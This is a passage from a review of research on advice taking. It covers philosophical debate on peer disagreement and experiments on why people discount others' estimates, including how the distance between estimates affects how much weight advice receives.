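Philosophers have asked a closely related question about epistemic peers, people who have seen the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. When two peers disagree, how far should each move towards the other's view?

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view, which says that a person who disagrees with a peer should think they are both equally likely to be right. The main argument is about two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them is entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, this friend could expect to have been right in about 70 and conclude that they are clearly the better judge. Elga calls it absurd to draw this conclusion only from the fact that the two disagreed, and it would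 be just as absurd if the friend really were the better judge.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends work out in their heads what each of five diners owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. When they have disagreed in the past, they have been right equally often, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. He welcomes such disagreements as a chance to correct one's own mistakes.

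In Elga's version, people should ask how likely they would have thought it, before working through the question, that they would be right given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. So they don't always have to meet in the middle. Suppose two friends each calculate an equal share of a modest dinner bill, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Most people would say in advance that if a friend's answer looked insane to them, the friend had probably made the mistake. The one who got $28 can therefore favour that answer, unless they know that it looks just as insane to the friend.

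Elga uses the same idea to answer the worry that equal weight would force people to give up every controversial opinion. Suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right as often as she is herself. So Beth isn't Ann's peer on this subject, however clever and well informed she is. The difficulty is that Beth can reason about Ann in the same way.

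Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that the equal weight view ignores the two people's original evidence. Suppose they share evidence that makes 0.2 the reasonable probability for a hypothesis, but one of them gives it 0.8 and the other 0.2. If they split the difference, both end up at 0.5. The person who assessed the evidence correctly has to move as far as the person who got it wrong, and the evidence itself no longer affects the result.

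In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but one person misreads it and arrives at 0.7, and the other misreads it and arrives at 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. Kelly finds it hard to believe that averaging two mistaken estimates could make 0.8 a reasonable opinion.

Kelly thinks people should take their peers' opinions into account. He imagines a mathematician who has found a sound proof, but whose colleagues, one after another, say it is faulty. The mathematician should become less certain, even though the colleagues are wrong, because anyone can make a mistake without noticing. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what others made of it. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until the original evidence hardly matters.

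Defenders of equal weight can answer that the person who was right has no neutral way of knowing it, because the friend who misread the evidence would appeal to it with the same conviction. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, defends the principle behind this answer, which is that people must assess an opposing opinion independently of the reasoning that led them to their own. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person reasoning, but denies that this makes them equally good grounds for belief. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* responds to Kelly's challenge and holds that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

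The equal weight view is awkward to hold because many able philosophers reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a rule of always giving ground can produce incoherent advice when the dispute is about the rule itself. His solution is to give ground on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted that he was less confident in his view than he would be if all excellent epistemologists shared it, but probably still more confident than the view allows.

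### What the variance formula can settle

The formula supports averaging as a policy. If two people are equally accurate over many questions, and neither can tell who is closer on a particular one, the midpoint gives the smallest expected squared error. Kelly could accept this. He agrees that if two people have equally reliable thermometers that read 68 and 72 degrees, they should trust neither reading more than the other, because the readings are all the evidence they have.

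Most judge-advisor experiments don't involve peers in the philosophers' sense, because the judge and the advisor draw on different memories. Two people who have studied the same evidence are more likely to make the same mistakes. If they are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is still 0.5, but using it may improve accuracy only slightly.

The result is also about estimates of a quantity and doesn't carry over directly to probabilities. The judge in the earlier example starts at 70%, hears an independent advisor report 80% and correctly ends at 90%. Taking the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities, which Weber describes as the standard interpretation of equal weight, would give only 75%. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses a rule called upco, which in certain cases in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. For a yes-or-no question, it multiplies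 the two probabilities and rescales the result, so 0.7 and 0.8 become 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.9.

The formula also cannot determine what it is reasonable to believe in a single case. A judge who has worked out the right date and then moves halfway toward a wrong one has followed a good policy but ended up with a worse answer. Whether the judge should have made an exception depends on how well people can recognise when they have reasoned well.

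In Yaniv's third study, half of the made-up dates pointed toward the truth and half away from it, and the students gave the helpful ones more weight, about 0.34 compared with 0.28. The advice contained no information of its own, so the students must have known something that their first estimates didn't fully reflect. That knowledge can justify giving advice a low weight on some questions, but it can't easily justify a low average weight, because if judge and advisor are equally accurate overall, the advice should deserve more than half the weight on other questions.

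## Why do people favour their own judgement?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for egocentric discounting. Each implies a condition under which people should stop favouring their own estimates, so experimenters can test it by creating that condition.

| Explanation | People should stop favouring their own estimate when... |
|---|---|
| They know their own reasons but not the advisor's | they know both sets of reasons, or neither |
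| They believe that they are better than the average advisor | they rate the advisor as highly as themselves |
| They anchor on their first answer and adjust it too little | they have no first answer |
| They don't see why averaging reduces error | they understand how errors cancel |
| They are confident in themselves and distrust strangers | their trust in the advisor matches their confidence |
| They are cautious because advisors may be careless or dishonest | they know that the advisor is careful and wants what they want |

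*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that these mechanisms are not mutually exclusive. An experiment can therefore show that one of them is not the whole cause without ruling it out as a partial cause.

### Access to one's own reasons

If people weight an opinion by the evidence they can find for it, they will usually favour their own, because they know more about their own reasons than about an advisor's. For example, a judge who dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember why, perhaps from a lesson about the British Empire. When an advisor answers 1830, the judge learns the date but not the reasons for it.

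Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel defend this explanation in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. They reasoned that people with no opinion of their own should treat everyone's estimates alike. In their first study, 34 undergraduates estimated the calories in a named food, such as an orange, then saw five estimates from earlier participants and gave a final answer. Another 33 saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they could not form an opinion first.

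Students who knew the food repeated their own first estimate 52.5% of the time. The "blindfolded" students repeated the first estimate on their list only 12.3% of the time, and on average their answers were about equally far from all six estimates. They were also more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the students who knew the food.

In the second study, nobody had to type a first estimate, and the errors were again 66 and 76 calories. People seem to form an opinion as soon as they know the question, even unasked. In the third study, blindfolded students answered from five pieces of advice and then learned the name of the food. They changed about 80% of their answers, but their average error rose only from 64 calories to 66. Students who had known the food from the start had an average error of 78 calories.

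These results show that having an opinion makes people use advice less, but they don't show why, because several of the explanations in the table predict the same result. A student who doesn't know the food has no reasons for an estimate, no first answer to anchor on and nothing to feel confident about.

In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes tested more directly whether people discount advice because they remember the reasons for their own estimates. If so, discounting should have weakened when participants no longer had the cues behind their first estimates. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, by Trouche and colleagues, reports that it did not weaken.

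Trouche and colleagues asked online participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw each of their answers again, next to one that supposedly came from another participant, and could revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that the participant's own first answer appeared as the advice and a different number appeared as their own. For example, a participant who had answered 82 for Japan and 70 for Russia might see 70 as their earlier answer for Japan and 82 as someone else's.

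A judge who remembered good reasons for 82 should have moved most of the way back to it, which would give a weight well above 0.5. The weights below are for judges who said afterwards that they had not noticed the swap.

| Experiment | Judges who did not notice | Weight of advice on ordinary questions | Weight of the judge's own answer, labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up number presented as the judge's own | 76 of 99 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
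| Two of the judge's answers rearranged | 84 of 100 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Same, with both numbers lowered by 1 | 33 of 50 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Answers rearranged, judges asked to hurry | 37 of 50 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The judges favoured whatever number they believed was theirs. However, judges with good reasons for saying 82 were probably the most likely to notice the swap, and the analysis leaves out those who noticed. The experiments show that people discount advice even when they can't recall a reason for their own answer, but reasons may still make a difference to people who have them.

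In the first three experiments, judges also gave the disguised answers significantly more weight than ordinary advice. Trouche and colleagues suggest this is because the judges had seen those numbers before, and repetition makes a statement seem truer. Remembering some of the original reasons for the answers would have the same effect.

A defender of the access explanation could reply that judges invent reasons on the spot for any number they think is theirs. The fourth experiment was meant to test this by giving judges less time to invent reasons. Hurried judges discounted advice just as much, but they still took 5.4 seconds per answer instead of 6.3, which is long enough to think of a reason. Judges who took longer did not discount advice more, which is better evidence against the reply.

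The opposite test gives judges all of the other person's evidence. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Learning from Others* with 500 adults in Chennai, India, who guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. In one round, each participant drew two sets of balls, replacing each ball before drawing the next. In other rounds, a partner drew the second set. A partner's draw takes no skill and is exactly as informative as one's own.

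The experimenters measured how far a guess rose for each additional red ball (reds minus whites) in the second set. When participants drew the set themselves, their guess rose by 0.52 balls. When their partner drew it and the two talked face to face, it rose by about 0.24. When the experimenter told them exactly what the partner drew, it rose by only about 0.07. The best possible guesses would have risen by about 0.72.

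The last result might partly reflect distrust of the experimenter. But in a second experiment, with 292 adults, participants sat beside their partner and could watch the partner's draws, and they still responded 41% less to those draws than to their own. People can therefore favour their own evidence even when they know all of the other person's.

### Belief in one's own ability

Judges who overrate themselves will give advice too little weight. According to Trouche and colleagues, the judges in Soll and Mannes's experiment overrated their ability compared with the advisors', but controlling for this statistically did not eliminate their tendency to discount advice.

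If these ratings measure people's beliefs about ability imprecisely, controlling for the ratings removes only part of the effect of those beliefs. A stronger test uses judges who, on average, don't think they are better than the advisor.

Zonca and colleagues, in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, found that people can favour their own judgement even when they think an adviser is about as accurate as they are. In their first experiment, 46 people judged the direction in which dots were moving and received advice from seven artificial advisers, one at a time. They saw the correct answer after every trial. At the end of each block of 54 trials, they estimated how often they and the adviser had been right. Their estimates averaged 55% for themselves and 56% for the adviser, while the true figures were 46% and 45%. Yet they gave the advice a mean weight of only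 0.36.

One of the advisers was correct about 20 percentage points more often than the participant. Participants noticed and rated the adviser about 10 points above themselves, but still gave its advice less than half the weight on average. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and the adviser were, and participants still discounted its advice.

However, these ratings describe whole blocks of trials, and someone can accept that an adviser is right as often as they are and still feel sure about the dots they have just seen. The adviser also stated its confidence on every trial, which participants could have used to decide when to give way. Compared with a statistical model of ideal advice taking, they made almost full use of their own confidence but much too little of the adviser's. Unequal access to the two kinds of confidence seems to explain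 this better than vanity does, since people feel their own certainty directly but see the adviser's only as a mark on a scale.

### Confidence and distrust

Wang and Du argue in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* that the judge's confidence and distrust of the advisor must be considered together. In their first study, 50 people at a Chinese university estimated the number of coins in six photographs. The advice was always 20% above or below the true number. Participants rated their confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice from 0 to 6, using five questions for each.

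Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.24. Their average confidence was 3.43 and their average trust was 2.22. Participants who reported more trust gave the advice more weight, by 0.08 per point, and those who reported more confidence gave it less, by 0.07 per point. Together, the two ratings accounted for about half of the variation in weight between participants.

Wang and Du call these participants "very confident", although 3.43 is barely above the midpoint of the scale. The difference between the two ratings is more informative, but it is too small to explain all of the discounting. Their result implies that if trust had also risen to 3.43, the average weight would have been about 0.24 + 1.21 × 0.08 = 0.34, still well below 0.5.

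Their second study supports this calculation. Some participants saw clear photographs and others blurred ones, which lowered confidence but left trust almost unchanged.

| Photographs | Confidence | Trust | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3.52 | 3.37 | 0.36 |
| Blurred | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.45 |

When the photographs were clear, participants trusted the advice nearly as much as they trusted themselves, but moved their estimates only about a third of the way towards it. When the photographs were blurred, they trusted the advice more than themselves, but still gave it less than half the weight. Confidence in one's own estimate and trust in the advice both matter, but people seem to favour their own estimates even when the two are about equal.

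In the third study, Wang and Du described the advisor as either a trained expert or an untrained novice. Participants gave the expert's advice much more weight (0.51 compared with 0.20), but it was also more accurate, so the study can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of the advice's quality. In all three studies, participants rated their trust after giving their final estimates. Those who had followed the advice may have reported high trust because they had followed it.

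Even a perfect correlation would not explain why people trust themselves more than a stranger. Wang and Du accept that both attitudes may depend on whose reasons the judge can see.

### Anchoring on the first answer

People who start from a number and adjust it often stop too soon. A judge who first estimates 1905 and then adjusts toward an adviser's estimate of 1830 might therefore stop at 1885 without having any view about which of them is more accurate.

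Anchoring does not easily explain why some judges don't revise their estimates at all. It predicts many small adjustments, but Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students left more than half of their first estimates unchanged. They also favoured their own knowledge in the studies where nobody asked for a first estimate. Wang and Du cite earlier experiments in which people received advice before they saw the question and still discounted it.

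None of this is conclusive, because a number can act as an anchor without being written down. The students who knew the food may have thought of an estimate as soon as they read its name.

Conlon and colleagues' experiment gets around this problem. When participants drew both sets of balls themselves, they made one guess after the first set and another after the second. They readily moved away from their first guess when the new evidence was their own, giving the second set more weight than the first. Anchoring on the first guess would have led them to give the second set too little weight. In a model where an ideal reasoner would give each set a weight of 1, participants gave the first set 0.92 and the second 1.50.

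Anchoring may still play a part. Himmelstein and Budescu found that judges who compromised when estimating the distances between European capitals tended to settle closer to their own estimates, as anchoring predicts. But anchoring can't explain why people resist a partner's evidence more than their own.

### Failing to see why averaging works

People may ignore advice because, like most of those asked about the cinema forecasts, they see no benefit in averaging. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll found that this mistake was common whether participants reasoned from summaries of past performance, from particular pairs of estimates or from general principles. It was less common when the two estimates more often fell on opposite sides of the truth, and when the experimenters made this easier to see.

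Suppose a judge expects to be wrong by 10 years on average and the advisor by 12. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the midpoint of their estimates is wrong by only about 7.8 years on average (√(10² + 12²) / 2). A judge who mistakenly believes that averaging gives an error halfway between the two would expect 11 years, and would therefore ignore the advice entirely despite being only slightly more accurate than the advisor.

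Failing to realise that averaging reduces error doesn't explain why judges keep their own estimate rather than the advisor's. Soll and Mannes's participants were willing to average other people's estimates, but they may have done so only because they had no reason to prefer either person. If so, misunderstanding averaging does harm only when something else makes one estimate look better, and for most people that estimate is their own.

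People also combine estimates poorly when they have no opinion of their own to favour. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded students, who were in this position, missed by 66 calories, while a plain average of the six estimates would have missed by 55. Students who knew the food missed by 76, so about half of the gap between them and a plain average remained among the blindfolded students.

### Caution that may pay outside the laboratory

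Trouche and colleagues argue that discounting could be a useful default, which they call vigilant conservatism, whereas the explanations so far treat it as a fault. They reason that other people's interests rarely match one's own perfectly, so it is safer to favour one's own beliefs unless the advisor seems trustworthy or gives a good argument. Their account addresses what discounting is for, so it is compatible with any of the mental processes discussed above.

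Jaquiery (2021) makes a similar case in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, using computer simulations of evolution. Discounting emerged when advisors did not always try to help, when their advice was less accurate than the judge's own information, and when the judge did not know how to interpret an advisor's stated confidence. The second condition may be common in everyday life, because advisors don't have to live with the decision and so may put less thought into it.

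The simulations show only that evolution could have favoured discounting. Jaquiery also ran experiments to see whether people respond to the risk of dishonesty. In one, participants dated historical events with help from two advisors. They read that one advisor would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, a computer produced both advisors' dates in the same way. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer.

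The 17 people who provided usable data suspected the second advisor's advice more often. They gave advice a weight of 0.18 when they rated it deceptive, compared with 0.60 when they rated it honest. Even when they rated the advice honest, they gave it less weight if it came from the second advisor (0.48 compared with 0.67). A follow-up with 46 people, who met a new advisor on every trial, gave a similar result for groups of advisors (0.44 compared with 0.55), but the evidence for it fell just short of the standard Jaquiery had set.

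The weight of 0.67 shows that people don't always favour their own estimates. But the advice was much better than their first answers, missing by about 8 years on average compared with 19. If the errors were independent, the variance formula gives a best weight of about 0.85. Participants had only a few practice trials to learn how good the advice was, so it is unclear whether they were cautious or just didn't know. Jaquiery accepts that these experiments show people adapting to the situation, not a built-in default.

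Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel raised a different objection in a 2011 exchange with Hugo Mercier, one of Trouche's co-authors, on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*. General suspicion of what other people say seems to conflict with Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners normally assume that speakers are trying to cooperate. The exchange also touched on whether researchers could find a case in which the advisor's and the judge's incentives match perfectly.

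Conlon and colleagues tested people who had almost no reason to distrust their partners. They picked one guess at random from each pair and paid both partners equally for its accuracy, so people could only lose money by misleading a partner. People still discounted their partner's draws, even when they watched the draws and did not have to rely on the partner's report.

A defender of the caution explanation can say that people keep habits from ordinary life even where they are useless. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation hard to test, because no experiment of this kind could count against it if discounting advice is treated as caution even when there is nothing to be cautious about.

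### Ownership, and how the causes may combine

Conlon and colleagues' third experiment points to a simpler influence, whether people feel they produced the information themselves. They ran the urn task online with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. Overall, participants responded 17% less to a partner's draws than to their own, a much smaller difference than in Chennai. Doubling the payments did not remove the difference, and neither did barring the partner from guessing, which should have reduced any sense of competition.

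When participants clicked a button to make their own draws, they responded 17% to 19% less to their partner's draws than to their own. When all the draws appeared automatically, with only a label to show whose they were, the difference fell to 4%, which could have been due to chance. People seem to give more weight to information when they take an active part in gathering it.

In the life-expectancy experiments, by contrast, falsely labelling an estimate as the judge's own was enough to make the judge favour it. The two results are compatible because those judges had answered the questions and believed that the number on the screen was their answer. In an earlier forecasting experiment by Harvey and Harries, which Trouche and colleagues describe, people gave a forecast extra weight if it was their own or if the experimenters only told them it was.

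People are mostly unaware of this preference. In Conlon and colleagues' online experiment, 77% of participants said they had treated their own draws and their partner's the same, but they responded 15% less to their partner's. This counts against the idea that discounting is always a deliberate judgement about who is more skilled or honest. Forgetting the partner's draws probably doesn't explain the whole difference either, because participants who remembered every draw still responded 9% less to their partner's, though this result was only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

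The evidence rules out access to reasons, belief in superiority and anchoring as sole causes. Confidence and distrust also look insufficient, and a misunderstanding of averaging can't explain why people prefer their own estimate. Caution is harder to rule out, but it predicts the results of the urn experiments only if it is a habit people can't switch off.

Several of these causes could still strengthen each other. When Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded students learned the name of the food, their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their answers became no more accurate. So knowing something about a question can make people more confident without improving their judgement. If they also believe that compromise gives only average accuracy, a slight preference for their own answer is enough to make them reject the advice completely. Most of these experiments changed only one or two of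 the possible causes at a time, so they can't show how much each contributes.

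## Does advice count for less the further it is from one's own answer?

Whether distant advice counts for less depends on what a researcher measures. A judge can move further toward distant advice than toward close advice and still give it less weight. Early studies seemed to confirm that people resist advice most when it is furthest from what they already think, as one might expect if they favour their own answers.

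Suppose that a judge starts at 100 and then hears 110, 150 or 300.

| Advice | Advice distance | Judge's movement | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 50 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |

The further away the advice is, the further the judge moves, but the weight rises and then falls. It falls because the distance quadruples between the last two rows, while the movement less than triples. The advice of 300 changes the judge's answer most, even though it has a smaller weight than the advice of 150.

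### Near, intermediate and far advice

Yaniv tested the effect of distance in the second and third studies of historical dates. In the second, the computer ranked 120 other people's real answers to each question from nearest to farthest from the student's own estimate, then showed the student the answer 20%, 55% or 90% of the way down the list. On average, these answers were 24, 50 and 94 years from the student's estimate. In the third, the computer made up the advice by shifting the student's own estimate by 15 to 20, 40 to 45 or 70 to 75 years. The table shows the mean weight of advice separately for students with more accurate and less accurate initial estimates.

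| Advice | Students | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | More accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real answers | Less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up dates | More accurate half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up dates | Less accurate half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The more accurate students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own answer. The less accurate students did so only with the made-up dates, and not consistently. When those dates would have moved their answers away from the truth, these students gave near and far advice the same weight, 0.34.

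Yaniv explains the difference with a "latitude of acceptance", the range of opinions a person is willing to consider. People who know more may have a narrower range, so when they hear a distant date they conclude that the advisor is wrong, while people who know less suspect that they are wrong themselves. This fits the study with real answers, but with made-up dates the effect of distance did not differ significantly between the two halves.

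The students gave less weight to more distant advice but still moved further toward it. The made-up dates were at nearly fixed distances from their own answers, so multiplying weight by distance shows roughly how far they moved. The more accurate half moved about 5 years toward near advice, 12 toward intermediate advice and 17 toward far advice. The less accurate half moved about 7, 15 and 22 years.

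Yaniv's design could also have missed a curve that rises and then falls. Three categories give only three points, and if all three lie beyond the peak, the curve looks like a steady decline. In the invented example, a researcher who tested no advice closer than 150 would see only the fall. Yaniv's made-up dates were always at least 15 years away. The real answers were sometimes closer, but the average for the "near" category would have hidden a low weight on the very closest ones.

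### Six experiments with smaller steps

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, varied the distance between people's estimates and the advice they received in small steps. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 airline distances between European capitals. After each estimate, the computer raised or lowered it by 5% to 75%, in steps of 5%, and presented the result as the answer of someone who had ranked 7th out of 100 in an earlier experiment. They chose a good advisor so that the weight students gave the advice could either rise or fall.

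The other five experiments, with another 317 people, added questions about calories and historical dates, less competent or anonymous advisors, and gaps of up to 150%. One tested whether people respond differently when advice comes in distinct categories, by comparing small steps in distance with four fixed distances, and found no difference. The experiment on dates closely followed Yaniv's, with a similar bonus and a new anonymous advisor for each question. Weights still followed a curve, so the coarse categories are the most likely reason that Yaniv had not found one.

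In all six experiments, the weight rose steeply over the shortest distances and then drifted down. Schultze and colleagues fitted an equation to the combined data. Without a constant that was close to zero, it is roughly:

weight = 0.101 × ln(distance) − 0.0016 × distance

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the distance is a percentage of the initial estimate or, for dates, of a pretest group's average error on the same question. The next table applies the equation to a judge whose initial estimate is 1,000 km.

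| Advice distance | Weight of advice | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 8 km |
| 30% | 0.30 | 90 km |
| 64% (the peak) | 0.32 | 200 km |
| 150% | 0.27 | 400 km |

The rise is much better established than the fall. When Schultze and colleagues analysed the two sides of the peak separately, the weight of advice rose significantly with distance up to the peak in all six experiments. The fall beyond the peak, which is the effect earlier researchers had reported, was significant in only three, and in the combined data it could have been due to chance (p = 0.125).

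Near advice got little weight mainly because judges left their estimates unchanged, as the dual hurdle model showed for one of these experiments. In the first experiment and the one on dates, judges kept their estimates about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. This share dropped quickly as the distance grew, then levelled off. In the experiment that compared advisors, it levelled off at about 20% for a competent advisor and nearly double that for a less competent one. Counting unchanged answers avoids the instability of the weight, which is a ratio, when advice is very close to the judge's estimate.

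### Confidence after near advice

Judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after the advice. Their confidence rose most when the advice was closest to their own answer. In the first experiment, the fitted curve shows a gain of about 0.9 points for advice 5% away and no gain by 35% to 40%. The other experiments gave similar results, but in the one with four fixed distances, the pattern was clear only for a competent advisor.

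Average confidence rose even though most judges kept their estimates after the closest advice. If only the 20% who moved had become more confident, each would have had to gain about 4.5 points to produce that average increase. Many judges must therefore have treated the advice as confirmation while giving it a weight of 0.

Schultze and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have overstated how much people discount advice. That is a fair point about near advice, but it doesn't explain why judges ignored distant advice in a fifth or more of cases, since distant advice gave them little or no extra confidence.

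It is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified. In these experiments, agreement was no evidence that the judge was right, because the computer had derived the advice from the judge's own answer. The judges didn't know this, so their response may have been reasonable. Testing whether they gained too much confidence would require real advice from other people.

### Two theories of distance

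Yaniv's prediction came from research on persuasion. According to social judgement theory, which Sherif and Hovland set out in 1961, people are open to messages fairly close to their own attitude and reject extreme ones. In a 1966 experiment, Bochner and Insko urged people to sleep a certain number of hours a night, from eight down to none. Most people thought seven or eight was right. As the recommended number fell, they moved a smaller share of the way toward it and began to argue against the message or disparage its source.

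The theory predicts that absolute movement rises with distance, peaks and then falls. This can go together with a weight that falls in a straight line. If the weight is a − b × distance, then:

movement = a × distance − b × distance²

If the weight given to advice falls with distance d along a line a − bd, movement towards the advice peaks at d = a/(2b). The weights that Yaniv's more accurate students gave the made-up dates lie close to such a line, which puts the peak at about 115 years. No date was more than 75 years from the student's own answer, so the results are compatible with the theory but don't test whether movement eventually falls.

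Schultze and colleagues propose a simpler stimulus-response model, in which a larger gap between the advice and the judge's own estimate always produces a larger revision. Each extra kilometre or year of distance may add less to the revision than the one before, in which case the weight of the advice declines even though the revision still grows.

Neither theory alone predicts that judges will give little weight to advice close to their own answer. Schultze and colleagues therefore add a "region of practical equivalence", within which the difference seems too small to matter. Suppose every judge ignores gaps below a personal threshold and moves 40% of the way across larger ones. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 1% and 20%, only about a fifth of judges will respond to advice that is 5% away, and the average weight will be 0.08. The average will be 0.19 for advice 10% away and 0.40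 from 20% onward. It rises gradually even though each judge switches abruptly from ignoring advice to using it.

| Theory | Movement as distance grows | Weight as distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgement theory | Rises, then falls | Falls steadily |
| Stimulus-response model | Keeps rising, perhaps more slowly | Stays level or falls |
| Either theory with the zone added | Starts near zero, then follows the theory | Starts near zero, rises, then follows the theory |

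The zone is compatible with either theory, so only the response to distant advice can decide between them. In all six experiments, people moved further toward the advice as its distance from their own answer increased. In the last experiment, with 98 participants, this movement grew significantly more slowly at long distances but never fell. The stimulus-response model with the zone therefore fits best.

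Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that movement might still fall at distances beyond those they tested. If their equation for the weight held beyond 150%, movement would start to fall at about 200%. The model also doesn't explain why judges respond as they do. For example, the zone may partly reflect rounding, since a judge who thinks in hundreds of kilometres has no round number to move to between 1,000 and 1,050.

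Results from other tasks vary. *In human–machine trust* cites one study in which people gave distant advice more weight than near advice, and another in which distance made no difference. It suggests that distant advice can make people doubt either the advisor or themselves, depending on the task. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that a cancer-risk calculator's influence on family doctors did not fall substantially when its estimates conflicted with their own. In an earlier interview study, experienced doctors said they ignored such a calculator when it disagreed with them.

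### Several advisors and egocentric trimming

A judge with several advisors can leave out the opinions furthest from their own estimate, which Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) call egocentric trimming in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*. In their first experiment, 170 students dated 24 historical events and then saw two, four or eight answers drawn at random from a pool of other students' estimates.

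The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Suppose a judge dates the opening to 1905, and four advisors say 1830, 1860, 1875 and 1900. The average of all five dates is 1874. A judge who drops the two dates furthest from 1905 and averages the rest gets 1893. Trimming by consensus, which drops the highest and lowest of the five, removes the judge's own 1905 along with 1830 and gives 1878.

Yaniv and Milyavsky checked how close each rule came to the students' final estimates, and how accurate the students would have been if they had followed it. These are the results for eight advisors.

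| Rule | Average gap between the rule and the students' final estimates (years) | Average error if students had followed it (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the initial estimate | 38.2 | 71.5 |
| Average all nine estimates | 35.5 | 40.7 |
| Take the median (the middle estimate) | 33.0 | 36.9 |
| Drop the highest and lowest, average the rest | 34.6 | 38.8 |
| Drop the two furthest from one's own, average the rest | 29.0 | 41.3 |

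Egocentric trimming, which drops the opinions furthest from the student's own, came closest to students' final estimates when they had four or eight advisors, while the median came closest when they had two. But with four or eight advisors, even the best rule missed the final estimates by 27 years or more. Students also kept their initial estimates in 38% to 40% of cases. Because trimming produces an answer close to the student's own, it could fit best on average even if students never trimmed and sometimes simply kept their initial estimates.

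Yaniv and Milyavsky's second experiment tests this more directly. Each of 75 students saw two made-up dates for every question, one three times as far from their own estimate as the other. In a regression, the more knowledgeable students gave their own estimate a weight of 0.57, the near advice 0.35 and the far advice 0.10. For the less knowledgeable, the weights were 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23. Both groups gave the far advice significantly less weight than the near advice. However, the three dates are strongly correlated, which makes these weights unstable, and by another measure the less knowledgeable students used the far advice more.

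This experiment can't show that the trimming was egocentric either. The far date was always the outlier among the three, whichever side of the student's estimate the near date fell on, so a student who dropped the far date may have been siding with the majority.

Egocentric trimming harms accuracy most when there are few advisors. With four advisors, dropping the two most distant dates discards half of the advice. If students had always done this, their average error would have been 50.0 years, compared with 42.8 from averaging everything. With eight advisors, it would have been 41.3 years, compared with 40.7. The actual error of students with eight advisors was 47.8 years, so most of their extra error must have had other causes, probably including the many unchanged estimates.

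### When distance is a good reason to ignore advice

When two estimates are far apart, at least one must be badly wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. If both people's errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the best weight to give advice is the same at every distance. Two equally accurate people should meet halfway whether their estimates are 10 years apart or 80. They gain far more when the gap is larger, because moving halfway reduces the expected squared error by a quarter of the squared gap, which is 25 for a gap of 10 years and 1,600 for a gap of 80. Ignoring near advice therefore loses little accuracy in most settings, though Schultze and colleagues note that small errors can matter in the dose of a drug.

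Distance says more about who is wrong when people occasionally make wild mistakes, such as confusing one canal with another. Suppose that the judge does this 2% of the time and the advisor 10%, and that the gap is so large that exactly one of them must have done it. The probability that it was the advisor is:

(0.10 × 0.98) / (0.10 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.90) ≈ 84%

If the advisor makes wild mistakes much more often than the judge, the judge should give distant advice little weight. If both make them equally often, there is a 50% chance that the advisor is the one who is wrong, and the distance gives the judge no reason to prefer their own answer. If the judge makes them more often, a large gap is a reason to adopt the advice.

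Yaniv's more accurate students had some reason to think the advisor was wrong when the advice was far from their own answer. In the study with real answers, their estimates before seeing advice missed the true date by 35 years on average, compared with 64 for the less accurate students, and both groups received advice from the same pool. The less accurate students were right to stay open to distant advice, which helped reduce their error to 47 years.

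A judge with several advisors can compare their estimates with each other, which is a better way to spot errors than measuring the distance from the judge's own answer. If one estimate in ten is wildly wrong, a group of four advisors will include at least one such estimate 34% of the time. Yaniv and Milyavsky argue that it then makes sense to drop opinions far from the consensus. With four advisors, dropping the highest and lowest estimates would have given an average error of 40.4 years, almost 10 years less than dropping the two furthest from the student's own.

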